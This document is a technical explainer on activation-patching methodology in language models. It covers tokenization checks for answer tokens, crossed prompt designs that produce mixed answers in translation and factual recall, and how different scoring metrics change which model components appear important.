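Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "Rome" with a space in front and "Rome" without one are different tokens. After "The Colosseum is in", the model should predict the version with the space. Code that looks up the version without the space will score a token that the model is unlikely to predict there. It may also fail to detect that two answers share a first token, because the two versions of a word can split in different places.

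A trailing space in the prompt causes a related error. The prompt ends in a separate space token when tokenized alone, but the tokenizer may merge that space into the answer's first token when the prompt and answer are tokenized together. If it does, the experimenter runs the model on one token sequence and takes the answer's first token from another.

In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a rule that catches these errors. They patch models that must choose between "is" and "are", or between "himself" and "herself". Each answer must add exactly one token to the prompt, the two answers must have different token IDs, and adding the answer must not change the prompt's own tokens. They also record the token IDs and check them again before patching.

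Requiring single-token answers is stricter than requiring distinct first tokens. "New York" and "Paris" begin differently, so a first-token score can separate them, but the single-token rule would exclude "New York" if it takes two tokens. Under the stricter rule, the predicted token is the complete answer, not the start of one that could end differently.

Spaces can also create collisions. Some tokenizers encode the space before certain words or numbers as its own token, so all such answers begin with the same token. Dumas and colleagues end their prompts with an opening quotation mark, as in *English: "cloud" - Français: "*, so the French word has no space before it.

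An answer can have several acceptable capitalizations. "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS" usually begin with different tokens, and a model may well answer in capitals if the prompt is in capitals. An experimenter can accept all three, but each has to pass the same check, because a tokenizer might split "PARIS" and "PARMA" after "PAR" even if it keeps "Paris" and "Parma" whole. It is simpler to fix the form of the answer with a few examples in the prompt and then confirm that the model follows them.

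These cases suggest a check that an experimenter can run before any patching:

1. Write down every wording of each answer that should count as correct, including the capitalisation that the prompt calls for.
2. Run the tokenizer on the prompt alone and on the prompt followed by each wording.
3. Confirm that the prompt's own tokens are the same both times, and take the token that comes next as the starting token of that wording.
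4. Collect the starting tokens for each answer, and drop or rewrite the pair if any token appears in more than one set.

Step 2 requires the tokenizer of the model under study and the actual prompts, because a word's tokens can depend on what precedes it. The check covers only the answers on the list. For example, the token "nu" could also begin "nuit" (night), and the score for "nuage" would then also count "nuit", even if none of the sets on the list overlap.

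### Answers that already appear in the prompt

Distinct first tokens don't help if the model can copy an answer from the prompt. Fierro and colleagues removed prompts such as "Microsoft Outlook is developed by", where the answer is the first word of the prompt. The model may produce "Microsoft" either by recalling the fact or by copying the word.

Copying from the prompt can favour one of the two answers in a patching experiment. Suppose the target prompt contains the source answer but not the target answer. A patch that disrupts recall of the target answer may lead the model to copy the source answer from the prompt instead. The experimenter would see a switch to the source answer even though the patch carried no information about it.

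Researchers can also deliberately include the answers in both prompts. For *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) needed many patching results to train models that predict the outcome of a patch. To make the next tokens of the two prompts "meaningfully different", they added the same list of options to both. One prompt begins "Rome is the capital of" and the other "Paris is the capital of". Both then ask the model to reply with only one of France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown".

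The list sets both the options and their wording. The model should output "UK", so the experimenter doesn't have to accept "Britain" or "United Kingdom", and "UK" doesn't share a first word with "United States". But a list doesn't guarantee distinct first tokens. If it offered New Zealand and New Caledonia, both options could still begin with "New".

The list also changes what the experiment can locate. The option words are identical in both prompts, but they come after "Rome" or "Paris", so their activations can contain information about the city. In the training data that Li and colleagues collected from Llama-3.1-8B, one group of patches replaced the activations at the option that matched the unpatched answer, such as "Italy" in the Rome prompt, across layers 8 to 15. Of these 1,318 patches, 1,266 changed the prediction. Li and colleagues balanced their data between changed and unchanged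 predictions, so these counts don't measure how often such patches would normally succeed, but they do show that patching the options can change the answer. This effect may reflect how the model picks a word from the list, so it would be poor evidence about where the model recalls capitals.

In some tasks, the experimenter wants to study how the model picks a listed word. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B lists of items and asked it to find, for example, the fruit. The source prompt might ask for the fruit in one list and the target prompt for the vehicle in another. If a patch transfers the request for a fruit, the model should name the fruit in the target list.

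Sen Sharma and colleagues use two rules to exclude copying as an explanation for such a result. The two lists must share no items, and the source answer, the target answer and the expected answer after patching must all differ. The expected fruit doesn't appear in the source prompt, so the patch can't have copied its name from there. They also tested source lists that contained no item fitting the request (in this example, no fruit), and the patch still produced the expected item in 80% of cases.

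They then look for the most probable answer only among the items in the target list. This excludes other continuations, but it doesn't separate items that begin with the same token, as "pineapple" and "pine cone" could. In one of their experiments, Sen Sharma and colleagues used only single-token items for simplicity, which removes this risk as long as the items are all different.

### What the filters cost

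Each of these rules biases the set of prompts that remain. Requiring one-token answers favours short, common words, since rare words and long names are more often split into several tokens. It also favours languages that are well represented in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Requiring distinct spellings mostly removes names and words that two languages share. These may well be the words a model processes most similarly in both languages, so results from the remaining words could understate how much the model's processing of the two languages has in common.

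The spelling rule also affects languages unequally, removing up to a tenth of the Spanish pairs and almost none of the Arabic ones. For most languages, Fierro and colleagues used only facts available in all of them to make the comparison fairer, but the facts left after this filtering match less well across languages.

Experimenters face a similar choice when comparing models. They can keep only the pairs that pass under every tokenizer, which gives all models the same prompts but leaves mainly words common enough to be single tokens in all of them. Using a separate set of valid pairs for each model keeps more data, but a difference between two models may then come from the different words. Reporting results on both the shared pairs and each model's own set would show whether the choice matters.

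These losses can be small next to those from other filters. XGLM completed only 1,380 of 4,167 Spanish facts correctly, so requiring correct answers removed about two thirds of the facts, while the spelling rule removed at most about an eighth of the pairs. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 252 of 1,984 sentence pairs passed every check for one of the main comparisons. Those checks also required correct answers and imposed several technical conditions on the patches, so the total doesn't show how many pairs failed the token rule.

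Logic and arithmetic support the filters more than measurement does. Fierro and colleagues, for instance, report how many pairs remain after applying the spelling rule, but not what they would have found without it. Their figures allow a rough bound on the rule's effect. XGLM gave the target answer in English for 197 of the 759 usable Spanish pairs, or 26%. If all 90 excluded pairs had counted as successes, the rate would have been 287 of 849, or 34%. The same calculation for Korean raises the rate only from 47.1% to 47.3%.

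How close the unfiltered Spanish rate would have come to 34% depends on how often the model kept its usual answer on the excluded pairs. An experimenter who saved the patched predictions could check this without rerunning the model by scoring the predictions with and without those pairs.

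## Experiments in which the patched answer belongs to neither prompt

If two prompts differ in a single property, the experimenter expects the patched model either to keep the target answer or to switch to the source answer. If they differ in two properties, a patch can also produce a mixed answer, which takes one property from each prompt. Neither unpatched run gives that answer, so the experimenter can learn more about the patched site from it than from a switch to the source answer.

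Dumas and colleagues use this crossed design to study translation. In their example, the source prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian ("libro"), and the target prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The prompts differ in both the concept and the output language, so four answers are possible:

| Patched answer | Concept | Language | Simplest account of the copied activation |
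|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese word for lemon | Target | Target | It determines neither the concept nor the language |
| "limone" | Target | Source | It determines the language, while the concept still comes from the target prompt |
| Chinese word for book | Source | Target | It determines the concept, while the language still comes from the target prompt |
| "libro" | Source | Source | It determines both, or already contains the finished answer |

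An experimenter who measured only the probabilities of "libro" and the Chinese word for lemon would see both become unlikely wherever the model outputs "limone", and might conclude that the patch had broken the model.

The design works only if the first token distinguishes all four answers, which makes six pairs to check. If the tokenizer split both "libro" and "limone" after "li", the mixed answer would look like the source answer. A word with the same spelling in both languages, such as "Asia" in Spanish and English, would make a change of language undetectable.

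### Language before concept in translation

Dumas and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each prompt contained five example translations and then the word to translate, and ended with an opening quotation mark. They used 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair translating from German to Italian and the other from French to Chinese, and copied the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time.

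Patching any of layers 0 to 11 still produced the target concept in Chinese. Patching a layer from 12 to about 16 produced the target concept in Italian, and patching a later layer produced the source concept in Italian.

In one example of the middle result, the vector copied from the source run at layer 13 already specifies Italian as the output language. The later layers get the word to be translated from earlier positions, which still belong to the target prompt and contain the French word for lemon, so the model answers "limone". By about layer 17, the source run has already brought "book" to the last token, so the patch transfers the concept as well as the language.

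This account assumes that the vector at layer 13 doesn't contain "book" yet. Dumas and colleagues have evidence against the alternative, that the vector contains "book" but loses it when later layers bring in "lemon" from the target prompt. They also pasted the vectors into a prompt that only repeats words ("king king", "hello hello"), which has no "lemon" to interfere with "book", and they could recover the source concept only from layer 16 on.

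The early layers also need a check, because an unchanged answer could mean that the last token does nothing there. Dumas and colleagues built source prompts with the same layout as the translation prompts, but filled them with random words in random languages so that no correct completion existed. Patching from these prompts did not reduce accuracy through layer 11, so the last token's vector contains nothing specific to the translation up to that point.

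The vector still matters, though. When the source prompt consisted of only the final label and quotation mark, the probability of the right answer fell from layer 4 on. When they shuffled the characters of the source prompt, the probability was very low. They think the vector marks the place where the translation belongs. So the unchanged answers in layers 0 to 11 show that the two prompts' vectors are interchangeable there, not that the model could do without them.

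### Averaging a concept over several languages

The source concept in the target language, one of the four answers, never became likely in this experiment. The order of processing explains this, because if the last token receives the language before the concept, any vector that contains the source concept also contains the source language.

Dumas and colleagues produced the missing answer by patching a different position, the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced the vector there from a chosen layer onwards, because the concept seems to reach the end of the prompt over several layers. The model gave the source concept in Chinese with high probability when the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier. Patches that begin later come too late, because information about the word has already reached the prompt's last token.

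Two hypotheses fit these results:

- The model represents the concept independently of any language. It works out the output language, identifies the concept and then finds the word for that concept in that language.
- The concept is always entangled with the input language. The model represents something like "book in German" and uses a procedure specific to German and Chinese to translate it.

For ten languages, the second hypothesis requires 90 separate procedures, one for each ordered pair, while the first requires only ten. But the patch can work under either hypothesis, because in both cases the model translates whatever is at the word's position.

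Dumas and colleagues tried to separate the hypotheses by averaging. They took the vectors for one concept from five source prompts with different input and output languages, and pasted their average into the target prompt. If each vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part, averaging leaves the concept part intact:

average of (concept + language) = concept + average of the language parts

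If concept and language are entangled, the average mixes "book in German", "book in Dutch" and so on. No procedure for translating between a particular language pair fits this mixture, so translation should get worse.

Patching in an average over source prompts in different languages raised the probability of the right Chinese word compared with patching from a single source prompt. Dumas and colleagues suggest that averaging works like a majority vote, because the model may identify a concept poorly from its word in one language and better from its words in others. Averaging over five different sets of example translations, all from German to Italian, brought no such gain, so averaging alone doesn't explain the increase.

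The choice of languages is a weakness, however. The five input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the target prompt required an answer in Chinese, so one of the five averaged vectors came from the word that the model had to produce. This may account for part of the increase even if concepts are entangled with languages. A test in which no source prompt contains the answer would be better evidence.

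The result is also stronger evidence against complete entanglement than for complete independence. If the vectors for "book" share a large common part and each has a smaller part specific to one language's version of the concept, averaging them would probably still preserve the concept. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that concepts and languages may be entangled in subtler ways, and that they tested only simple concepts. Their words came from a list of things that can be shown in a picture, which leaves out words such as "Waldeinsamkeit", the German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods.

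They repeated both experiments on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. In these models, the target concept in the source language reached a smaller peak than in Llama 2 7B, which they take as a hint that the layers that compute the language and the concept overlap more. Averaging still improved translation in all three. A weak mixed answer at the last token therefore doesn't rule out that the model can use the concept independently of its language.

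### Relation, language and answer in factual recall

A factual prompt has more parts to separate. "The capital of France is" has a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and a language, and the model has to combine all three to reach the answer. Fierro and colleagues studied this process in XGLM and EuroLLM, which are decoder-only models like the others discussed so far, and in mT5, which has a separate encoder that reads the prompt before a decoder writes the answer. They copied the last token's vector at each layer, always from an English source prompt, and used three kinds of pair:

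| Same in both prompts | Source prompt and answer | Target prompt and answer | Possible mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | "The capital of France is" (Paris) | "The language spoken in Germany is" (German) | "Berlin", "French" |
| Relation | "France's capital is" (Paris) | "La capital de Alemania es" (Berlín) | "Berlin", "París" |
| Subject | "France's capital is" (Paris) | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (francés) | "París", "French" |

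Prompt pairs in the same language show at which layer the copied vector specifies the relation and at which layer it contains the answer. For example, the source prompt might be about the capital of France and the target prompt about a different fact about Germany. If the patched model outputs "Berlin", the vector specifies that the answer should be a capital, but the model still takes the country from the target prompt. If patching at later layers produces "Paris" instead, the vector already contains the answer.

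Pairs with the same relation test whether the vector specifies the language before the answer. "Berlin", the target answer in English, means that the vector specifies English but not yet a city, while "París", the source answer in Spanish, would mean that it specifies a city but not yet a language. All three models often gave the target answer in English. EuroLLM did so for 34% of the Spanish pairs and 76% of the Korean pairs. No model gave the source answer in the target language for more than 9% of the pairs in any language.

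Pairs with the same subject separate the relation from the language. If the relation arrives first, a patch should produce "París", because the vector asks for a capital and the target prompt still determines the language. If the language arrives first, it should produce "French". These are the shares of pairs that gave each answer for three of the target languages:

| Model | Target language | Source relation, target language ("París") | Target relation, English ("French") |
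|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | Spanish | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| XGLM | Russian | 64.8% | 4.1% |
| XGLM | Arabic | 40.1% | 1.9% |
| EuroLLM | Spanish | 41.7% | 2.8% |
| EuroLLM | Russian | 61.7% | 9.3% |
| EuroLLM | Arabic | 52.8% | 0.8% |
| mT5 | Spanish | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| mT5 | Russian | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| mT5 | Arabic | 1.9% | 7.5% |

In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation clearly tends to arrive first. The exceptions are based on few pairs. For Vietnamese, EuroLLM gave the first kind of answer 4 times and the second 8 times, out of about 100 pairs each. For Ukrainian, XGLM gave each kind 6 times out of 35. Fierro and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models first encode which relation to look up, then add the output language, and then apply this combined instruction to the subject.

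In mT5, both mixed answers were rare. Results from the other two kinds of pair suggest that this is because the relation and the language arrive at overlapping layers, about 15 to 21 for the relation and 15 to 19 for the language. Fierro and colleagues point out that mT5's decoder can read the encoder's finished output at every layer, so it doesn't need to collect the two pieces of information at different stages. They leave open whether mT5 represents them separately.

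### Why the order differs between the two tasks

Dumas and colleagues found that the output language comes first, while Fierro and colleagues found that it comes after the relation. The experiments compare language with different things, although both groups describe this as a difference between their results.

The rival property is the concept in translation and the relation in factual recall. The concept largely determines the answer, so its closest counterpart in factual recall is the answer itself, such as the city of Berlin, which also comes after the language. The relation specifies what to do with the subject, so its counterpart in translation is the instruction to translate. Dumas and colleagues compared prompts that shared this instruction, so patching between them couldn't reveal when it arrives.

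The full order in factual recall is relation, language, answer. Translation could follow the same order, with the instruction to translate coming first. Fierro and colleagues give a compatible explanation, treating the last token's vector as a function that the model will apply to the subject. In translation, that function is to translate. On this view, the model in both tasks forms the instruction, which includes the output language, before it retrieves the content the instruction applies to.

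Other differences between the studies may matter. They have no model in common, and the translation prompts demonstrate the output language in five examples, while the factual prompts indicate the language only by being written in it. An experimenter could test the proposed order by pairing a translation prompt with one with a different instruction, such as naming the opposite of a word, and giving the two prompts different output languages.

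### Moving a question from one text to another

Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, found a similar separation between an instruction and its material in many more tasks. Their prompts contain a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as a question about the story. Suppose the source prompt asks for the city in one story, and the target prompt asks for the main character's name in another. The target story is about Bob in Paris. If a patch moves only the request, the model should answer "Paris". Variengien and Winsor call this effect request-patching.

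One experiment copied the last token's residual stream from a source prompt into a target prompt in the open model Pythia-2.8b. The model still gave the target prompt's answer when the patch was before layer 13, and it gave the source prompt's answer when the patch was after layer 27. With patches at layers 15 and 16, it answered the source prompt's question about the target prompt's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions.

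The effect jumped from almost nothing at layer 14 to its full size at layer 15. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model works out much of the request at the tokens of the question, rather than all of it in one layer, and that attention then copies the result to the last token. The plot would then show the layer at which the result reaches the last token, not where the model computes it.

The experiments covered 18 models, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and 15 tasks, including questions about stories, translation, factual recall and code. The analysis included only the 106 model-task pairs with more than 70% accuracy. In 98 of these, patching at some layer gave the mixed answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives a right answer. The main exception was a task that involved continuing abstract patterns, where the effect seemed to be absent in large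 models.

In the longer preprint, *Look Before You Leap* (2023), Variengien and Winsor constructed the prompts so that every request in a task makes sense for every context, since otherwise the mixed answer would not exist. Different requests about the same context must also have different answers, so that the next token shows which request the model answered.

Even under these rules, the mixed answer can be the same as the target answer. Variengien and Winsor drew the two prompts of each pair at random, so some pairs may contain the same request. In their accuracy score, they correct for this by subtracting what the model would achieve by answering a random request, but they don't correct the probability score used for the figure of 98. If a fifth of the pairs shared a request, for example, a score of 70% would correspond to only 62.5% for the other pairs, assuming the patch left the shared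 answers intact. The central finding would probably hold, but some of the 98 combinations might fall below the threshold.

A mixed answer also allows a check that an ordinary switch doesn't, because the experimenter can write a third prompt that normally produces that answer. Variengien and Winsor did this in Pythia-2.8b, using the target prompt's story followed by the source prompt's question. The later components' effects on the answer and the heads' attention patterns differed by less than 12% between the patched run and the run on this third prompt. This suggests that the patched model reached the answer in its usual way, although they tested only a narrow set of questions.

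Another experiment used request-patching to protect a model from distracting text. Text inserted into stories led Pythia-12b to name the wrong city. Patching in the request from one trusted prompt raised its accuracy from 15.5% to 97.5%. The correct cities can't have come from the trusted prompt, because that prompt's own answer was never a possible answer to the other prompts.

### Five candidate answers

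A patch that moves a request could also move the position of the source answer. If the source answer was the first item in its list, the patched model might simply choose the first item in the target list. Sen Sharma and colleagues designed an experiment with Llama-70B that tells these possibilities apart. One source prompt asks for the fruit among "Cherry, Knife, Pen, Ambulance", and the target prompt asks for the vehicle among "Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone". They patched the residual stream at the last two tokens, one layer at a time, and tracked five answers:

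| Answer | Role in the two prompts | What a rise would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Scooter | Target answer | The patch doesn't change the choice |
| Cherry | Source answer | The patch moves the finished answer |
| Peach | Fruit in the target list | The patch moves the request |
| Binder | Same position in the target list as "Cherry" in the source list | The patch moves the position |
| Watch | Unrelated item in the target list | The patch disturbs the choice in general |

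Sen Sharma and colleagues made sure all five tokens were distinct and the item in the matching position satisfied neither request. Without the second rule, the item in that position could have been the fruit, and the experiment couldn't have distinguished the effect of the request from the effect of the position.

When the question came after the list, the item that fitted the source request became the strongest candidate in layers 30 to 55 of the model's 80 layers, with a success rate of about 70%. The item in the matching position rose less, which suggests that the vectors also contain some positional information. After layer 60, the source answer was the strongest candidate. The unrelated item also rose slightly in the middle layers, although nothing in the source prompt favours it, so an equally small rise in another item would not be good evidence that the patch had moved specific information.

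When the question came before the list, the patch again raised the score of the item that fitted the source request, but never above that of the target answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that a model given the question first can mark each item as a match or not while processing the list, then find the marked item at the end. Changing the request at the end has little effect because the marks are already in place. The weak effect alone therefore does not show that the last tokens contain no usable request.

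To test this, they replaced the list items' vectors with vectors for the same words from neutral text with no question. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but stayed at 96% when it came last. They also planted the mark on a third item, which answered neither the source question nor the target question. With the question first, the model chose that item when they also patched the last two tokens in early to middle layers.

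The request was still partly present at the end of these prompts. Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the query vectors of selected attention heads, which determine what each head attends to, from prompts with the question first into prompts with the question last. In about 40% of cases, the model then chose the item that fitted the source request. The same kind of information therefore had a clear effect in one target prompt and almost none in another.

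Request-patching, by contrast, also worked when Variengien and Winsor mixed prompts that put the question before the story with prompts that put it after. Prompt order evidently doesn't have the same effect in every task and model, so experimenters have to test both orders before generalising.

### Other routes to a mixed answer

A mixed answer is good evidence that a patch at that site can move one property without the other, provided that the property attributed to the source prompt does come from it. Fierro and colleagues always used English source prompts, and a multilingual model may default to English when something disrupts its choice of language. Some of the English answers to their Spanish or Korean prompts could therefore be defaults rather than effects of the source prompt. The experiment by Dumas and colleagues is less open to this objection, because disruption alone would not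 obviously lead a model to answer a French-to-Chinese prompt in Italian. They also tracked the English words for both concepts, which would reveal a shift to English.

A default to English can't explain why XGLM and EuroLLM gave the source relation's answer in the target language, so the evidence that the relation comes before the output language is stronger than the evidence about when English appears. Repeating the experiment with Korean source prompts and Spanish target prompts would help show whether the English in the earlier answers came from the source prompt or from a default. If the patched model answered in Korean, the language must have come from the source prompt. If it answered in English, it had probably fallen back on a default.

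Experimenters also have to count answers that are not on their list. The following invented results for 100 pairs show how leaving them out can reverse a comparison between two layers:

| Result | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Target answer | 40 | 5 |
| Target concept in the source language | 30 | 5 |
| Source concept in the target language | 0 | 0 |
| Source answer | 10 | 0 |
| Anything else | 20 | 90 |
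| Share of the mixed answer among all outputs | 30% | 5% |
| Share of the mixed answer among the four listed answers | 37.5% | 50% |

The patch at layer B makes the model fail in 90% of cases, but layer B still looks like the better place to move the language if the experimenter reports only shares of the four listed answers.

For pairs in the same language, Fierro and colleagues plot how many patches at each layer produce one of the four valid answers, so readers can compare the total with the 1,000 pairs to see how many outputs match none of them. Readers can't do this with the percentages for the mixed answers. In XGLM, for example, the two mixed answers make up only about a quarter of the Spanish pairs with the same relation. The remaining pairs may have switched directly from the target answer to the source answer, which would suggest that language and answer arrive close together, or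 the patch may have produced something unrelated, which would suggest damage.

### When no mixed answer appears

Failing to find a mixed answer is weaker evidence than finding one. Two properties may reach the last token in the same layer, as may happen in mT5, so that no layer has a vector containing only one of them. The properties could still occupy different parts of the vector, but a patch that replaces the whole vector moves both and can't show that they are separate.

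In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) modelled the vector for a simple sentence as a sum of components, each of which ties a word to a grammatical role, such as "linguist" to subject. Their source prompt begins "the linguist will see the student", and the target prompt has "actor" in place of "linguist". Both prompts continue with the passive version of the sentence but leave out the final noun, which the model has to supply. Zhang and McCoy calculated a replacement vector by changing only the subject component, rather than patching in the vector from a second run.

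The calculated vectors had almost the same effects as ordinary patches. Across layers and token positions, the correlation between the two sets of results was above 0.999 in the open-weight models OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

This supports the idea that a vector can have separable parts, but it doesn't test whether an experimenter can move one part without the other. The two prompts differ only in the subject, so replacing the whole vector would also change only the subject. A crossed version would use sentences that differ in both subject and object, replace only the subject component, and prompt the model for each noun separately. If the components are separable, the model should output the source prompt's subject and the target prompt's object, even at a site where replacing the whole vector changes both.

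## How a single predicted token is scored

A patched run produces one logit per vocabulary token at the first answer position. To compare thousands of runs, the experimenter has to reduce each run's logits to a single number. The choice of metric can change which sites look important, even when the prompts and patches stay the same.

### Four scores

Suppose the source answer is "Paris" and the target answer is "Rome". Four scores are common:

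- **Top-token match.** The score is 1 if "Paris" has the highest logit and 0 otherwise. The average over many pairs is a success rate.
- **Probability.** The score is the probability of "Paris".
- **Logit difference.** The score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", which experimenters usually convert into recovery.
- **KL divergence.** The score compares the probabilities of all tokens in two runs. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all tokens of P × ln(P / Q). It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and it grows when Q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under P.

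Zhang and Nanda measure the effect of a patch against the unpatched target run, as the rise in the probability of the source answer, the recovery, or the fall in KL divergence from the source run.

In this invented example, the vocabulary consists of two city names and the token "the". The source prompt is about the Eiffel Tower. In the target run, noise hides the landmark, so the model favours neither city and predicts "the". The patch adds 3 to the logits of both cities.

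| | Source run | Target run | Patched run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of "Paris", "Rome", "the" | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Probability of "Rome" | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Probability of "the" | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Logit difference | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the source run | 0 | 1.56 | 0.54 |

The probability of "Paris" almost quadruples, and the KL divergence falls by about two thirds, mostly because "the" is now unlikely, as it is in the source run. The logit difference stays at 0, so recovery is also 0. The top-token match depends on how the code breaks ties.

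A site that carries only the information that the answer is a city could produce this result. The logit difference doesn't register such a site, which is appropriate when the experimenter wants to find where the model distinguishes Paris from Rome. Probability is more useful for finding where the model computes that a city should come next.

When a task has many right answers, the logit difference has to compare sets of tokens. For year completion, Zhang and Nanda add up the logits of all later years and subtract the logits of all earlier ones. After "1745", there are 54 later two-digit endings and 45 earlier ones, so adding 1 to every logit would raise this score by 9 without changing any probability. Averaging the logits within each set avoids this problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly scores ten confidence levels by subtracting the mean logit of the other nine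 from the logit of the original level.

### How the score changes the location

Zhang and Nanda compared probability and logit difference on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They restored MLP outputs five layers at a time at every token position. Then they added up the effects over all layers, once for the subject's last token and once for its middle tokens, and divided the first sum by the second:

| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
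|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The 2022 work that located factual recall at the subject's last token corrupted prompts with noise and scored the predicted token by its probability. With this method, the subject's last token has a larger total effect than its middle tokens, but scoring by logit difference instead reverses that order. Probability also favoured the last token more strongly than logit difference did, both when Zhang and Nanda restored a different number of layers together and when they repeated the experiment on GPT-J.

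Part of the reason may be that probability isn't proportional to the logits. Suppose only "Paris" and "Rome" have appreciable probability, and the logit difference ("Paris" minus "Rome") in the target run is −6. Patching one site adds 2 to the logit difference, which raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.002 to 0.018. Patching another site instead adds 6, which raises the probability to 0.5. The second effect is 3 times as large by logit difference but 32 times as large by probability. A probability plot can therefore show a sharp peak where a logit-difference plot shows a gentle one.

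Probability also levels off near 1. Raising the logit difference from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016 to the probability of "Paris", which is already 0.98.

Comparisons between models can depend on the score too. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that models answer correctly until a persuasive passage leads them to a wrong option. They copied one attention head's attention pattern from the run without the passage into the run with it. In OLMo-2 7B, this raised the correct option's logit by 1.35 and its probability by 27 percentage points. For one head in Qwen-3 4B, the logit rose by 6.92 and the probability by 28 percentage points. The Qwen head looks about five times as influential as the OLMo head by logit, but about equally influential by probability.

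Probability, logit difference and KL divergence often agree on which heads help the model answer correctly. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" in IOI sentences, all three picked out the same five heads. On year completion with token replacement, logit difference picked out five helpful heads, KL divergence four of those five, and probability three of those four.

### A harmful head that probability misses

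In the IOI experiment, logit difference and KL divergence detected both of the heads that Wang and colleagues found to make the right answer less likely. Probability detected only one of them and missed head 10 in layer 11, usually written 11.10.

Zhang and Nanda were denoising, so they copied the head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run. This should make the original correct answer less likely. But that answer's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03.

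A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The average was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a harmful head had to lower the probability by about 0.027, from 0.03 to 0.003. Head 11.10 was not detected because it lowered the probability by only 0.022, roughly three quarters of the available 0.03.

Two variations support this explanation. Adding noise left the right answer with an average probability of 0.13, and the probability metric then detected both harmful heads. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones left the right answer with an average probability of only 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither head, though logit difference still could.

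KL divergence isn't a reliable alternative here. When Zhang and Nanda replaced only the first two names, they found both harmful heads using logit difference but neither using probability or KL divergence.

Noising should make harmful heads easier to detect by probability because it starts from the clean run. The right answer has an average probability of 0.48 in that run, which leaves plenty of room for it to rise when a harmful head is disabled. Zhang and Nanda didn't test this direction.

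### Top-token matches near a tie

A top-token match scores a patch 0 if it closes half the gap between the target and source runs without changing the top token. It can also exaggerate a small effect. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the source run and −0.1 in the target run. A patch that raises it to 0.1 closes only about 5% of the gap but scores 1.

Averaging over many pairs doesn't remove this problem, because the success rate depends on how many pairs are close to a tie before patching. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives that, when the logits change by small random amounts, the share of predictions that flip is proportional to the size of the changes and to the density of predictions at a tie between the top two tokens. The paper is about compressed models, and a patch is not a random change, but the same reasoning applies, so equal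 shifts in the logit difference will flip more answers in a set of prompts with more near-ties.

Experimenters who compare success rates between two models or two sets of prompts should therefore also compare the unpatched margins. Alternatively, they can exclude near-ties, as Sun and colleagues do by requiring a minimum probability margin for each example. The results then apply only to answers that the model gives with some confidence.

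Some papers count how often the top token changes, instead of how often it matches the source answer. In a noising experiment, this metric scores a patch that makes the model output gibberish the same as one that switches the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

### Small denominators

Recovery is unstable when the source and target runs have nearly equal logit differences. An error of 0.1 in the patched run's logit difference changes recovery by 0.01 if the source and target values are 4 and −6, but by 1 if they are 0.3 and 0.2. A few pairs with such a small gap can dominate an average over hundreds of pairs.

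*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) removes pairs with small denominators before calculating recovery, leaving 229 of 256 pairs in one task. An experimenter can instead average the logit differences over all pairs and then divide once. This keeps the pairs with small denominators but gives more weight to those with large ones.

Scores that divide by a probability have the same weakness. An earlier study of arithmetic in language models used a two-term score, whose first term divided the rise in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced that study's very pronounced peak using token replacement, and found that the first term usually dominated because its denominator was tiny. For example, a rise of 0.1 would contribute 100 if the corrupted-run probability were 0.001, but only 1 if it were 0.1.

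*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) divides the drop in the original answer's probability by the probability that remains after the patch. If the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.08, the score is 9, and if it drops to 0.008, the score is 99, although both patches remove at least 90% of the original probability. The paper plots this score on a logarithmic scale because it has no upper limit.

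### What KL divergence leaves out

KL divergence, which Peng and colleagues used for their model with parallel residual streams, doesn't show which answer a patch made more likely. Suppose the target run gives "Paris" and "Rome" a probability of 0.2 each and "the" 0.6. One patch changes these to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and another changes them to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both patched runs have the same KL divergence from the target run, although the first patch favours "Paris" and the second "Rome".

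Measuring the divergence from the source run instead would distinguish these two patches, but it would still give credit for changes unrelated to the choice between the answers, such as the drop in the probability of "the" in the three-token example.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) points out that a score measuring only distance from the corrupted run can rank a component highly because patching it moves the output away from both the corrupted and the clean distribution. The study therefore also used a directional version of KL divergence that takes both distributions into account. This gave similar results to logit difference, which remained the main score.

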